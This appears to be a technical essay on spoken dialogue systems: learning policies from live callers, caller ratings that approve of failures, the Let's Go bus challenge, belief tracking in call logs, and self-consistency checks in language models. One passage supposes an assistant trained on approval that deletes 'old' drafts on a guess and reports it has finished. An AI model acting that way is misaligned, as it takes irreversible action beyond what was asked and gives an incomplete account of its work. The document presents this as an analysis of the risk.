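Crowdsourcing made larger trials possible. *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues) described how to hire callers through a website where people do small tasks for pay, with virtually no supervision. With thousands of calls available, researchers could try training a policy with people instead of a simulated user.

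The grid method learns slowly because it averages the rewards at each point separately. A Gaussian process instead treats the expected rewards in similar situations as related. If confirming works well when the most likely goal has a probability of 0.6, the estimate for confirming at 0.65 rises too. The designer chooses a function, called the kernel, that determines how closely any two situations are related. In a simulated voicemail task, Gašić and colleagues found that a Gaussian process with a well-chosen kernel came close to the best possible policy after 400 dialogues. With a poor kernel, it at first learned no faster than the grid method.

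A Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of each reward estimate, which helps the program avoid testing actions on callers when they are unlikely to turn out better. At each turn, the program draws a random value from each action's range of plausible rewards and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose confirming has an estimated reward of 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and offering a venue has an estimate of 6 with a standard deviation of 4. The program will offer a venue about 31% of the time, because that might well turn out to be better. If further calls reduce that standard deviation to 1 and the estimate stays at 6, the share falls to about 8%. The program will almost never choose an action with an estimate of −5 and little uncertainty, whereas a learner that explores by picking actions at random would keep trying it on callers.

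In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues started with a policy that acted at random and updated it after every call. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls to ask about restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. Each caller had an assigned task and, at the end of the call, pressed 1 if they believed they had completed it or 0 if not. The policy received the usual rewards, with a 1 counting as success.

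One early caller wanted a pub that had a television and allowed children. When the caller asked whether a pub called The Avery allowed children, the system gave the pub's phone number. When the caller said goodbye, the system tried to confirm a request for a French restaurant. Within about a week, another caller with a similar task got The Avery's name, address, postcode and phone number in three requests.

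After 680 calls, callers rated the policy about as highly as one trained on a simulated user that took several person-years to develop. This was an advance, although the policy used only four numbers summarising the belief. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues later described the early studies of this kind as limited to very low dimensions.

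### Callers who approved of failures

As the trial continued, the policy's success rate rose and fell in a slow cycle of about 1,500 calls, although Gašić and colleagues had expected it to level off at its best performance. Around the 1,500th call, callers' ratings also stopped tracking the share of tasks the system had actually completed. To find out why, the researchers compared each rating with a check of whether the system had given everything the task required.

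| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers who reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Reported success after a complete task | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Reported success after an incomplete task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

People readily recognised failure when the system behaved erratically, and some marked down calls that had given them everything they needed. But when the system behaved sensibly, about two-thirds of those who had not completed their task still reported success.

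Some of these ratings are less wrong than they look. If a caller forgot to ask for the postcode, the task would count as incomplete even if the system had answered every question correctly. The tasks were also invented, and a caller who really had children with them would be more likely to notice that a pub didn't admit children. Ratings in the 2008 trial matched measured success only weakly, and Gašić and colleagues concluded that such ratings would be useful only from people who really needed the information.

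Even callers with a real need may misreport whether the system met it. Young and colleagues expect many people to answer "Did the system give you all that you asked for?" with a polite yes whatever happened, and others to say no because they had hoped for something the system could never do. A person may also say yes because they don't know that the answer they got was wrong. If a caller asks for a cheap restaurant and the system names an expensive one without mentioning the price, the caller won't discover the mistake until they get to the restaurant.

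Wrong ratings harmed learning more than misheard words did. In simulation, reversing the success signal in 30% of dialogues hurt the policy far more than adding errors to what the caller said at rates of up to 50%. Gašić and colleagues also compared the rating with the completion check in 1,952 of the recorded calls and found that the two agreed in 1,362. A policy trained on only those 1,362 calls did better in simulation than one trained on the full set, despite having 30% less data.

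Callers' rating mistakes tend towards approval, and more so as the system gets better at sounding sensible, so averaging over more calls does not remove the bias. With perfect knowledge of the outcome, the reward scheme gives a success 20 points more than a failure, so a question that takes off one point is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. With ratings like those of the simulation-trained policy, a success receives 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 points on average and a failure receives 0.68 × 20 = 13.6. The difference is then only 5.2 points, and the same question has to raise the chance of success by about 19 percentage points to be worth asking. Unless callers reward the question itself, a policy that learns from these ratings will ask too few questions.

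Developers of language-model assistants also train them on people's approval, and the calculation suggests a risk in doing so. Suppose an assistant guesses which drafts are "old", deletes them and reports that it has finished. The person may approve at once and miss a file two weeks later. If the assistant asks which drafts to delete, it takes up the person's time immediately, and the person doesn't see any loss this prevents. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation will therefore tend to favour guessing. Hired raters with time to check an answer may catch factual errors that a caller with a keypad would miss, but they are poorly placed to judge intent, because often only the person who made the request knows what it meant.

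Su makes the same point about spoken systems in a doctoral thesis, and adds that asking people whether they succeeded can be intrusive. Su instead trains a neural network on earlier data to estimate success from the dialogue. Gašić and colleagues suggest watching what people do next, such as making a reservation or hanging up. An assistant's developers could similarly record whether someone restores a deleted file or repeats a request, though a person who never notices the mistake will do neither.

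### The same systems, before and after the public called

The callers in all these trials had been assigned their tasks. Carnegie Mellon's Let's Go system, by contrast, served people in Pittsburgh who needed bus information for themselves. It had answered the local transport authority's phone line outside office hours since March 2005 and had taken more than 130,000 calls. A caller gave a departure stop, a destination and a time, and the system looked up the bus.

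Four teams supplied systems for this task in the 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a rehearsal in which the callers were mostly speech researchers from around the world. A website gave them journeys to ask about, mainly in pictures to avoid suggesting any wording, and each person called every system twice. System 2, a graduate student's class project, had connection problems and a low success rate, so the organisers left it out of the public test. The other three took turns on the real line in July and August 2010, two days at a time, for 14 days each.

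The organisers checked every call by hand. They counted a call as a success if the system gave a correct timetable or correctly said that no bus was available. They also accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk and a time within an hour of the one requested. The published figures exclude calls in which nobody spoke.

| | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion, researchers | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
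| Task completion, public | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Word error rate, researchers | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Word error rate, public | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Average call, researchers | 155 seconds | 96 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Average call, public | 111 seconds | 80 seconds | 126 seconds |

The rehearsal figures for task completion come from 75 to 91 calls per system and have standard errors of about four to five percentage points. The public figures come from 430 to 670 calls per system and have standard errors of about two points. Systems 1 and 4 did slightly worse with the public, but chance could explain the drops. System 3 fell by almost 25 points, nearly six times the standard error of the change. It had been clearly first in rehearsal, but its public result was not reliably different from system 1's.

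By the organisers' counts, about 14 of every 100 public callers to system 3 got no answer, 18 were wrongly told that there was no bus or that the system didn't cover the route, and three or four got a wrong timetable. In rehearsal, the corresponding numbers were about one, zero and nine. When system 3 did give the public a timetable, it was right 94% of the time, more often than in rehearsal. Some callers who got no answer may have hung up because their bus had arrived, but a false "no bus" is a misunderstanding that matters to someone waiting at a stop.

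### How the prompts shaped the errors

System 3 used the fewest confirmations, which helped make its calls the shortest in both tests. When researchers made the calls, this seemed to have no drawbacks. System 1 confirmed extensively and needed the most turns. System 4 was the most directive, always asking for one piece of information at a time, and it often confirmed implicitly.

Black and colleagues trace much of the reversal to speech recognition. Systems 3 and 4 had almost the same word error rate in rehearsal, but when the public called, the rate rose by about 15 points for system 3 and eight for system 4. The public used shorter utterances than the researchers did and often called in worse acoustic conditions. That should have affected both systems, so the organisers looked to the design of the conversation to explain the gap. A question such as "Where are you leaving from?" encourages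 a short, predictable answer, which is easier to recognise. Speech researchers probably know how to talk to a recogniser whatever the question, so they needed this guidance less. The organisers say only that the prompts probably contributed, because they didn't vary them separately.

The description of one entry, in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge* by Thomson, Yu and colleagues, fits this account. It reports 67 successes in 75 rehearsal calls for Cambridge's version of BUDS, which matches system 3's results. Callers could give any information at any point, and the recogniser used the same model of likely wording throughout the call. This helped when callers strayed from the question, but it also let the recogniser return words that made no sense as an answer. The Cambridge system beat the baseline by 24.5 points in rehearsal. If it was system 3, its lead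 fell to 4.3 points with public callers, with a standard error of about three points.

The same system tracked probabilities but followed a hand-written policy, so the fall can't have come from a policy that had learned to exploit a simulated user. The researchers in the rehearsal made real phone calls, but their results were still misleading. Employees who test an assistant may also produce misleading results if they know what it can handle and phrase their requests accordingly. Ordinary users are harder to understand when an assistant invites them to ask for anything than when it asks a specific question, even if they type.

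### Did tracking probabilities help?

In their 2013 review, Young and colleagues identify systems 3 and 4 as POMDP systems and system 1 as the hand-built baseline. They compare the three using curves that estimate the chance of success at each word error rate. System 1 was slightly better when there were few errors, which they attribute to its years of refinement. At high error rates, both POMDP systems did better despite very short development times. This is the pattern that the theory predicts. (Elsewhere the review describes the POMDP systems as consistently ahead of the baseline, which overstates the result.)

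Black and colleagues, who drew the original curves, emphasise how similar they are. As word errors increased, success fell in much the same way in all three systems, even though their designs were quite different. On this reading, system 4 did best with the public mainly because it had fewer errors to deal with. Systems 3 and 4 were both POMDP systems, so the use of a POMDP can't explain the difference in their results either.

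Comparing systems at equal word error rates has a further drawback, because a system's questions affect how many errors it gets. If system 3's open style caused some of its errors, the comparison doesn't count those errors against it. Thomson and Young had warned about this in their account of the BUDS trial and argued for comparing systems under equal noise instead.

The raw completion rates avoid that problem, and they favour the POMDP systems, with system 4 leading the baseline by 11.6 points. But each system had its own recogniser, prompts and development history, and the organisers suspected that phone faults had kept some calls from reaching system 3. The public test is therefore good evidence that a new POMDP system could outperform an established hand-built one with real callers, but weak evidence that belief tracking was the reason. The laboratory trials had isolated the dialogue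 manager by giving every version the same recogniser and speech output, but the recruited users had no real need for the information they requested about Jasonville.

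## What the call logs of two public systems showed

The 2010 challenge compared whole systems, so it couldn't isolate the effect of belief tracking. Call logs allow a narrower test, because they contain both the recogniser's latest guess and the belief the system calculated from it. In *Challenges and opportunities for state tracking in statistical spoken dialog systems*, Williams (2012) ran this test on two versions of AT&T's bus-information system for Pittsburgh. The 2010 version, which took 779 calls that summer, was AT&T's entry in the challenge and completed a larger share of public calls than any other entry. The 2012 version took 1,037 calls between late December 2011 and early February 2012.

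Both versions asked for one slot at a time: the bus route, the origin, the destination and, unless the caller just wanted the next few buses, a day and a time. Each slot had its own belief state. A hand-written policy confirmed the most likely value implicitly if its probability was high and explicitly if it was moderate, and asked again if it was low. Williams used the same thresholds for every slot and didn't tune them, partly because a belief is supposed to be a real probability, so it should mean the same thing everywhere.

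### How often the top belief was right

Professional transcribers listened to the callers' answers and marked each entry on the N-best lists as right or wrong according to its meaning. They accepted "Ingram station" when a caller said "Ingram bus station", but rejected "Braddock" when a caller said "Braddock, North Braddock". Williams then compared how often the belief state's most probable value was right with how often the recogniser's top guess was. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

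| Slot | Answers, 2010 | Change from tracking, 2010 | Answers, 2012 | Change from tracking, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 1,495 | +5.9 | 2,955 | +0.6 |
| Origin | 1,197 | −1.4 | 1,656 | +1.8 |
| Destination | 1,148 | −0.9 | 1,592 | +2.4 |
| Day | 175 | +8.6 | 128 | −2.3 |
| Time | 155 | −1.9 | 237 | −3.8 |

Half of these ten changes were statistically significant. Tracking gained about 1.8 points in 2010 and 1.1 points in 2012, weighted by the number of answers. These gains are small, and they were measured against a weak baseline, the latest guess. Commercial systems commonly keep the reading with the highest confidence score so far. *Discriminative state tracking for spoken dialog systems* (Metallinou, Bohus and Williams, 2013) applied that rule to logs from both versions and found that it beat the tracker that had handled the calls.

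The sizes of the changes are less certain than their directions. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* (2011), Williams's first study of the 2010 version, relied on one transcriber and reported changes of +2.0 points for routes and −10.8 for times. For every slot, the change has the same sign as in the later study, but some of the sizes are very different.

The N-best lists also left less room for improvement than designers had hoped. Williams had estimated in 2010 that when the top guess is wrong, the right answer is further down the list about half the time. In the bus logs, Williams found that the figure was 46% for days, but only 28% for routes and 11% for places.

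### Four ways to overrule the latest guess

The top belief can differ from the recogniser's latest guess for four reasons, and Williams found examples of each in the logs.

Sometimes the confidence scores changed the order of the N-best list. When the system asked for a departure time, one caller said "seven AM". The recogniser ranked "seven PM" first, but the program that assigned the confidence scores scored "seven AM" higher, so "seven AM" got the higher belief.

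A strong prior could have the same effect. Another caller asked for the 54C bus, and the recogniser ranked "84C" first and "54C" second. The 54C had a much higher prior, which more than made up for its lower score.

The tracker could also combine lists from different turns. One caller said "Highland Ave" twice. The recogniser's top guess was "Ridge Ave" the first time, with Highland fifth on the list, and "Heron Ave" the second time, with Highland third. Highland was the only street on both lists, and the tracker gave it the highest belief.

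Finally, the system could keep favouring a correct answer from an earlier turn after a later recognition error. A caller said "tomorrow", which the recogniser returned with medium confidence. When the system asked again, the caller repeated it, and the recogniser returned "July 8th" and five other wrong days with very low confidence. The system still gave "tomorrow" the highest belief, even though it wasn't on the second list.

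Williams measured how much each mechanism changed accuracy. Each cell gives the 2010 figure, then the 2012 figure, in percentage points. More than one mechanism can affect the same answer, so the rows don't add up exactly to the totals above.

| Slot | Re-ordered scores | Priors | Combined lists | Earlier confidence carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | +1.5 / −0.2 | +5.4 / +0.5 | −0.2 / −0.8 | +1.3 / +1.5 |
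| Origin | −0.1 / −0.1 | −1.7 / +1.1 | +0.2 / −0.2 | +0.2 / +1.2 |
| Destination | −0.3 / 0.0 | −1.5 / +1.1 | −0.3 / +0.1 | +0.8 / +1.8 |
| Day | +0.6 / 0.0 | none | +5.7 / −2.3 | +2.3 / 0.0 |
| Time | −2.6 / −1.7 | none | −0.6 / 0.0 | +1.3 / −1.7 |

Carrying earlier confidence forward was the most dependable of the four, with gains in eight of the ten cases. Re-ordering was an unintended side effect of the scoring program's design. The program estimated the probability that the top guess was right and the probability that one of the lower guesses was right, then divided the second probability among the lower guesses. If the runner-up received most of that probability, it could overtake the top guess.

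This usually did harm. In 2010, the scores re-ordered 505 of the lists for route questions, which moved the right route into first place 36 times and out of first place 63 times. A bug that favoured the runner-up was partly to blame, but the problem remained in 2012 after Williams retrained the program on the 2010 calls. The 1.5-point gain for routes probably came from the priors, which often favoured the same route as the re-ordered scores and corrected many of the bad changes.

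### Priors guessed from bus stops

For the 2010 version, Williams set each place's prior roughly in proportion to its number of bus stops, rather than using the existing records of what callers had asked for. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and had a prior of 0.018, while "airport" covered one stop and had a prior of 0.00079. The evidence for the airport therefore had to be about 23 times as strong as the evidence for downtown to produce the same belief. But the airport was a popular destination, and some neighbourhoods with many stops had almost no requests. These priors lowered accuracy for both origins and destinations. In 2012, Williams based the priors on the requests in the 2010 calls, and they raised accuracy.

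Priors helped with routes in 2010 for a different reason. The recogniser could return any of about 100 routes, but the system had timetables for only eight, and most callers knew which ones. When an uncovered route topped the recogniser's list, it was usually an error, and its very low prior pushed it down. By 2012 the system covered about 40 routes, so errors were harder to spot and the gain from priors fell from 5.4 points to 0.5. A strong prior of this kind helps people with common requests, but the rare caller who wanted an uncovered route would have had more trouble getting the system to recognise it.

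### A bug that made tracking look good

A programming error contributed a lot to the biggest gain in the first table, 8.6 points for days in 2010, by making the prior for each date almost ten times too small. The average belief in a correct date was therefore 0.60, compared with 0.90 for a correct route. Since both slots had the same thresholds, the system often asked callers to repeat a date that it already had right. Each repetition gave the tracker another list, and so another chance to improve on the latest guess.

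Williams fixed the bug affecting days in the 2012 version but introduced the same bug for times. Callers again had to repeat themselves, but now accuracy also fell, because the re-ordered scores had often put a wrong time first and the tracker carried the mistake into later turns.

Results for days got worse in 2012 mainly because of the user model. On a Friday, one caller asked for buses "today", and the system replied, "Did you say Friday?" A caller may well say no to this and ask for today again. The designers had written the user model by hand, and it gave zero probability to a "no" after a correct confirmation. The right day therefore fell nearly to the bottom of the belief state, and asking for it again did little to raise it.

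A small nonzero probability would have prevented most of the damage. If the model had assigned "no" a 5% chance after a correct confirmation and a 95% chance after a wrong one, a belief of 0.90 in Friday would have fallen to 0.32. If the caller's next answer had then favoured Friday by 10 to 1, the belief would have recovered to 0.83.

### When the same error happens twice

Williams examined by hand the 125 cases in which combining lists had made the result worse. In 107 of them, or 86%, the cause was that the recogniser had made the same mistake more than once. Without those cases, combining lists would have improved accuracy overall.

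In one call, a caller who wanted the 61A bus said "sixty one a". The recogniser returned "sixty one", "g one" and several other results, all wrong. The system asked again, the caller gave the same answer, and this time the recogniser put "sixty one a" first and "sixty one" second. A conventional system that used the latest top result would have had the right route, but the tracker gave "sixty one" the highest belief because it counted both answers as support for it.

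In the logs, when callers said "twenty eight x", a few wrong results accounted for most of the confusions. The belief update goes wrong here because it assumes that errors are evenly spread, as the 2007 travel test did, and so treats a repeated result as strong evidence.

The voicemail example shows how such errors affect a decision. After one "delete" result, the belief in "delete" was 0.653. A second, independent "delete" result raised it to 0.868, which gave deleting an expected reward of about +1.7.

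Suppose the second result merely repeats the first, because the caller's accent or a bad line affects both in the same way. After a first "delete", a second is then equally likely whether the caller wants to save or delete the message. The odds are multiplied by 1 instead of 3.5, so the belief that the caller wants to delete should stay at 0.653, and deleting has an expected reward of about −3.7. Among callers in this position, 35% want to keep the message, but the system estimates 13%.

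Real errors will usually fall between these two cases. Suppose the second result copies the first half of the time and is independent otherwise. After a first "delete", the second result will also be "delete" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the caller wants to delete, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the caller wants to save. The second "delete" then multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4.

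| How often the second result copies the first | Correct belief in "delete" | Expected reward for deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.868 | +1.7 |
| 20% of the time | 0.799 | 0.0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.727 | −1.8 |
| Always | 0.653 | −3.7 |

Copying in one case out of five is enough to eliminate the benefit of deleting. More repetition increases the error, because a system that assumes independence raises its probability with every copy. After five "delete" results, that probability would be above 0.99, high enough for an action whose failure does 99 times as much harm as its success does good. If all five results had the same cause, the correct probability would still be 0.653.

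A different question might help such a caller, but repeating the same one can't. The voicemail system could ask the caller to press a key, which avoids the speech recogniser. After repeated trouble with a place name, the bus systems asked for a neighbourhood instead of a stop, though Williams didn't measure how well this worked. Researchers also trained trackers directly on logged calls, so that the trackers could learn which errors tend to recur.

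### Beliefs as a guide to acting

A system also has to decide when its best reading is good enough to accept. Williams compared the belief with the recogniser's confidence score by counting how many right and wrong readings each would let through at every possible threshold. The belief did better for routes and days in 2010, but only because more of its top readings were right. Where tracking hadn't raised accuracy, the belief separated right readings from wrong ones no better than the confidence score did, and for times in 2012 it did noticeably worse.

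This is a bigger problem for the theory than the small gains in accuracy. The calculations of when to act, confirm or ask depend on the probability of the best reading. If the belief is no better a guide than the score from a single turn, planning with it may add little protection against acting on a mistake. Williams concluded that better estimates of the priors and error rates might not be enough, and that the form of the update itself could be at fault.

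The evidence comes from one developer's tracker, which had several known bugs and could not use information about one slot to infer another. The 2012 results for origins and destinations show that tracking can help real callers when the priors match what people want. But the 2010 version had the best completion rate in the challenge even though its tracker was less accurate than the latest guess on three of its five slots. Other factors, such as its narrow questions, probably contributed more to its success.

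### Asking a language model twice

Developers often run a language model several times on the same request and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The answers vary because the model chooses each word partly at random. An assistant can also treat disagreement among the answers as a cue to ask what the user wants, on the reasoning that answers should differ when the model is uncertain. This has the same weakness as counting repeated "delete" results, since every sample comes from the same model and the same input.

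*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested the idea on programming requests. One exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number. The request supports either reading, so a careful programmer might have asked which was meant.

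The researchers took 378 short exercises whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each, then ran the programs on test inputs to compare their behavior. For 50% to 73% of the altered exercises, depending on the model and the type of change, all ten programs behaved identically. In 23% to 55% of cases, all ten were also wrong, compared with 10% to 11% with the original descriptions.

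Disagreement was still informative, because the programs differed almost three times as much on average when the description was incomplete or unclear. An assistant therefore has good reason to ask the user a question when its samples conflict. Agreement between samples is much weaker evidence that the assistant has understood. The altered descriptions may exaggerate the problem, since some could have left out facts that nobody would guess, but such omissions wouldn't explain why a model made the same guess ten times.

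Richter and Papadakis also simulated an assistant that asks a question whenever its programs disagree, with a language model playing the user. On the ambiguous exercises, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 51%, compared with about 76% on the original descriptions. In 23% of the exercises it returned a wrong program without asking anything. Its questions also covered only the differences between programs it had already written. If two programs shared a wrong assumption and differed only in how they handled an empty list, it would ask about the empty list rather than the assumption.

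Taking more samples helps a little. With the original descriptions, going from ten samples to 25 cut the share of consistently wrong answers from 11.1% to 8.5%. If a model produces a different reading a quarter of the time, ten samples have about a 6% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that any missing reading has a probability below 1%, a developer would need about 300 samples per exercise, which would cost more than $391 in total with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 samples only show what the model tends to write, and the person may have wanted something it never writes.

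*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this limit. When several samples continue from the same partial plan, they are independent given that plan, but they all inherit its mistakes. Their agreement can establish that the answer is reliable given that plan, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliable the model would be if it started again with a different one. The shared plan plays the same role as the caller's accent in the voicemail example.

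### How common repeated errors are

Similar patterns appear in tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, where the question is clear and only the answer is in doubt. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each question and picked out the errors that recurred in every one. Other errors became much rarer as models got larger, but these did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector based on disagreement between samples scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the other errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones.

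Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. When the mistake is about a fact, a second model's answer is therefore better evidence than another sample from the first. A second model may help less with an unclear request, because both models lack the same information. Two assistants asked to "delete the old drafts" may both assume the same common meaning of "old".

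Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can persist across repeated samples. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong on a law school admission test, and a vote among five samples corrected neither.

Step-by-step reasoning made errors less common but more alike, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). The study compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

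On that set of maths problems, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, for both reasoning models and others. Resampling is therefore useful for catching occasional slips, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model has misread a request, because an unclear request, unlike a clear maths problem, may have several sensible answers.

Ambiguity can even make a model look more certain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often respond to an unclear question with a general answer that fits several meanings. Such an answer gets a high probability, and repeated samples agree, even though the model hasn't identified what the person meant. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes having the model list a request's possible meanings and measuring the uncertainty over them. The best versions of this method detected ambiguity better than resampling and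 produced far less text. An assistant could list several meanings of "old" before deleting anything, though it would still miss any meaning the model didn't propose.

### A model checking its own reading

Another option is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is right. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with six models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

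All six models were also more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. After the researchers adjusted for some models accepting more answers in general and some mistakes being easier to believe, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

Hiding the first answer wasn't enough to fix this. When a model that had made a mistake solved the problem again without seeing its earlier answer, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A narrower test helped more. If the two attempts disagreed, the researchers had the model look for one visible feature that would distinguish the answers, without telling it which was which. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. The models were fairly small, and reading a scan is a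 different task from reading a request, so these rates may not apply to a large assistant.

*Discover and Prove* (2026) gives more direct evidence about misreadings, from a system that solves maths problems. Having the model check its work cut minor calculation errors in algebra and number theory from nine to four. It did little for combinatorics problems that the model had misunderstood, including some where it had added conditions that weren't in the question. Checking the steps can miss a misreading because each step may be correct for the misread problem.

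Models do better when the check is about the request itself. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous. When asked to answer the same kind of question, they nearly always did so without asking what the person meant. Background documents made them even less likely to ask, because the documents made an answer easier to produce.

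## Tests on recorded dialogues

Williams's study of the bus logs evaluated a single tracker, which had bugs. To compare methods fairly, researchers had to run many trackers on the same calls. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Williams, Raux and colleagues, 2013) describes a competition built for this purpose. The organisers released more than 15,000 recorded calls that bus passengers in Pittsburgh had made to three research groups' systems. Each team wrote trackers, ran them on a set of test calls and sent back the trackers' probabilities.

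At each turn, a tracker gets only what the original system had logged up to that point, including its prompts, the N-best lists and the confidence scores. For each slot, it returns a probability for every value that has come up so far, and one for "none of these". The organisers then compare its output with labels showing which values were right.

To make the labels, people transcribed the calls and a program matched the easy cases. Three paid workers judged the rest, and the organisers settled the roughly 4% of turns where the workers disagreed. A label applied until the caller hung up or started over, so the test assumed that goals didn't otherwise change.

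This design is cheap, because no team has to build a telephone system or find callers, and every tracker faces the same speech.

### The bus challenge

Nine groups entered 27 trackers. The organisers added two simple baselines, one that kept the value with the highest confidence score so far and one that always answered "none of these". The last column of the table gives the share of entries that had a higher average accuracy than both baselines.

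| Test set | Similar calls available for training | Beat both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many, from nearly the same system | 75% |
| 2 | Many, with the same recogniser but a different dialogue manager | 89% |
| 3 | A few, from nearly the same system | 48% |
| 4 | None | 38% |

On the training calls, 82% to 93% of the entries beat the baselines. Much of what the trackers learned was therefore specific to the dialogue systems in their training data.

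Training data doesn't fully explain the results, since more trackers succeeded on set 2 than on set 1. Both sets came from a system whose confidence scores were poor at separating right results from wrong ones. The main baseline relied entirely on those scores, so it was easy to beat. Trackers beat it mostly by better identifying which of the recogniser's top results were correct, and rarely by promoting a value from lower down the N-best list.

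Of the four sets, set 3 had the most informative confidence scores. Judging by the number of calls, it came from the 2012 version of AT&T's system, where Williams had also found that tracking added little. A designer with a good confidence score has less to gain from a tracker.

### Generative and discriminative trackers

The belief update described earlier uses a generative model, which describes how goals lead to words and words to recogniser output. The update works backwards from that output to infer the goal. The designer needs a probability for each step, and the model has to include any relationship between pieces of evidence.

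A discriminative model goes straight from the evidence to the probability that a value is right. In one common form, the program describes each candidate value h with a list of numbers called features, f₁(h), f₂(h) and so on, and computes

P(h is right) = exp(Σₖ wₖ fₖ(h)) / Σₕ′ exp(Σₖ wₖ fₖ(h′))

Training on labelled calls adjusts the weights wₖ until correct values tend to get high probabilities. The features can overlap freely because the model does not need to include a description of how the recogniser produced them.

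Žilka, Marek and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Bayesian Discriminative and Generative Models for Dialogue State Tracking*, entered one tracker of each kind. Their discriminative tracker had no learned weights at all, only a rule:

b′(v) = P(the caller just said v) + P(the caller didn't mention this slot) · b(v)

Suppose the belief in "centre" is 0.9, and the latest N-best list gives 0.3 to "north" and 0.7 to the caller not having mentioned an area. The belief in "centre" becomes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the belief in "north" becomes 0.3.

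The generative tracker assumed a 20% chance that the goal changed between turns, so its belief in a goal weakened when the caller didn't repeat it. If a caller clearly said "centre" and then talked about other things, the tracker's belief in "centre" fell from 0.8 to 0.68 to 0.61, while the rule kept it at 1.

With the original recogniser scores, the generative tracker was 88% accurate and the rule 89%, compared with 83% for the baseline. For two test sets, the teams also had output from a second run of the recogniser, in which the scores within each list were nearly equal. On that output, the generative tracker's accuracy fell to 76%, just below the baseline, while the rule's stayed at 88%. The rule also processed all the test calls in two and a half minutes, compared with 51 minutes for the generative tracker.

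Generative models have an advantage that these scores don't measure. *Optimizing Generative Dialog State Tracker via Cascading Gradient Descent*, by Lee, Lim and colleagues, points out that a generative model provides a single framework for tracking the goal and choosing actions. To decide whether a question is worth asking, a planner has to predict the answers, and a model that only judges evidence already received can't predict them.

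### Learning to distrust repetition

The call logs showed that repeated recognition errors mislead a tracker that treats each one as new evidence. Lee and Eskenazi (2013) explain in *Recipe For Building Robust Spoken Dialog State Trackers* that discriminative trackers can learn to discount these errors. One of their features is the highest confidence score a value has received so far. Others count how often a value's score has fallen into each of several bands.

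Suppose a caller wants the 61A. The recogniser returns "61C" twice, with a score of 0.3 each time, and "61A" once, with a score of 0.5. The summed scores favour 61C, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the highest single score favours 61A. If low-scoring repeats were usually wrong in the training calls, the model will learn a small weight for them. With a weight of 0.2 for each score in the low band and 1.0 for each in the middle band, 61C totals 0.4 and 61A totals 1.0. The formula then gives 61A a probability of 0.65.

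Other features recorded whether the caller had accepted or rejected a value when the system confirmed it, how common the value was in earlier calls, and the belief score a generative tracker gave it. Four of the five trackers that Lee and Eskenazi entered ranked in the top four for accuracy at the end of the call.

One of these learned from only 344 calls, taken from a system that used both implicit and explicit confirmations and had fairly well-calibrated scores. A similar model did much worse when trained on calls from a system that had poor scores and hardly ever used implicit confirmations. That model had little chance to learn what a caller's reaction to an implicit confirmation means.

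Many other discriminative entries lost to generative models or hand-written rules. Lee and Eskenazi blame overfitting, in which a model also learns patterns peculiar to its training calls. A tracker can learn that repeated low scores are suspect, but the weight it learns suits the recogniser it was trained with, and a score of 0.3 from another recogniser may mean something else.

### When goals and subjects changed

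Two later challenges used calls from people paid to look for places in Cambridge. In *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, by Henderson, Thomson and Williams, callers often changed their goal, usually the type of food. The test calls came from a dialogue manager that didn't appear in the training data. In *The Third Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, by the same three researchers, trackers were trained on restaurant calls and then had to handle pubs and coffee shops too, along with new slots such as whether a pub had a television. Accuracy here means joint goal accuracy, the share of turns on which a tracker gets every slot right.

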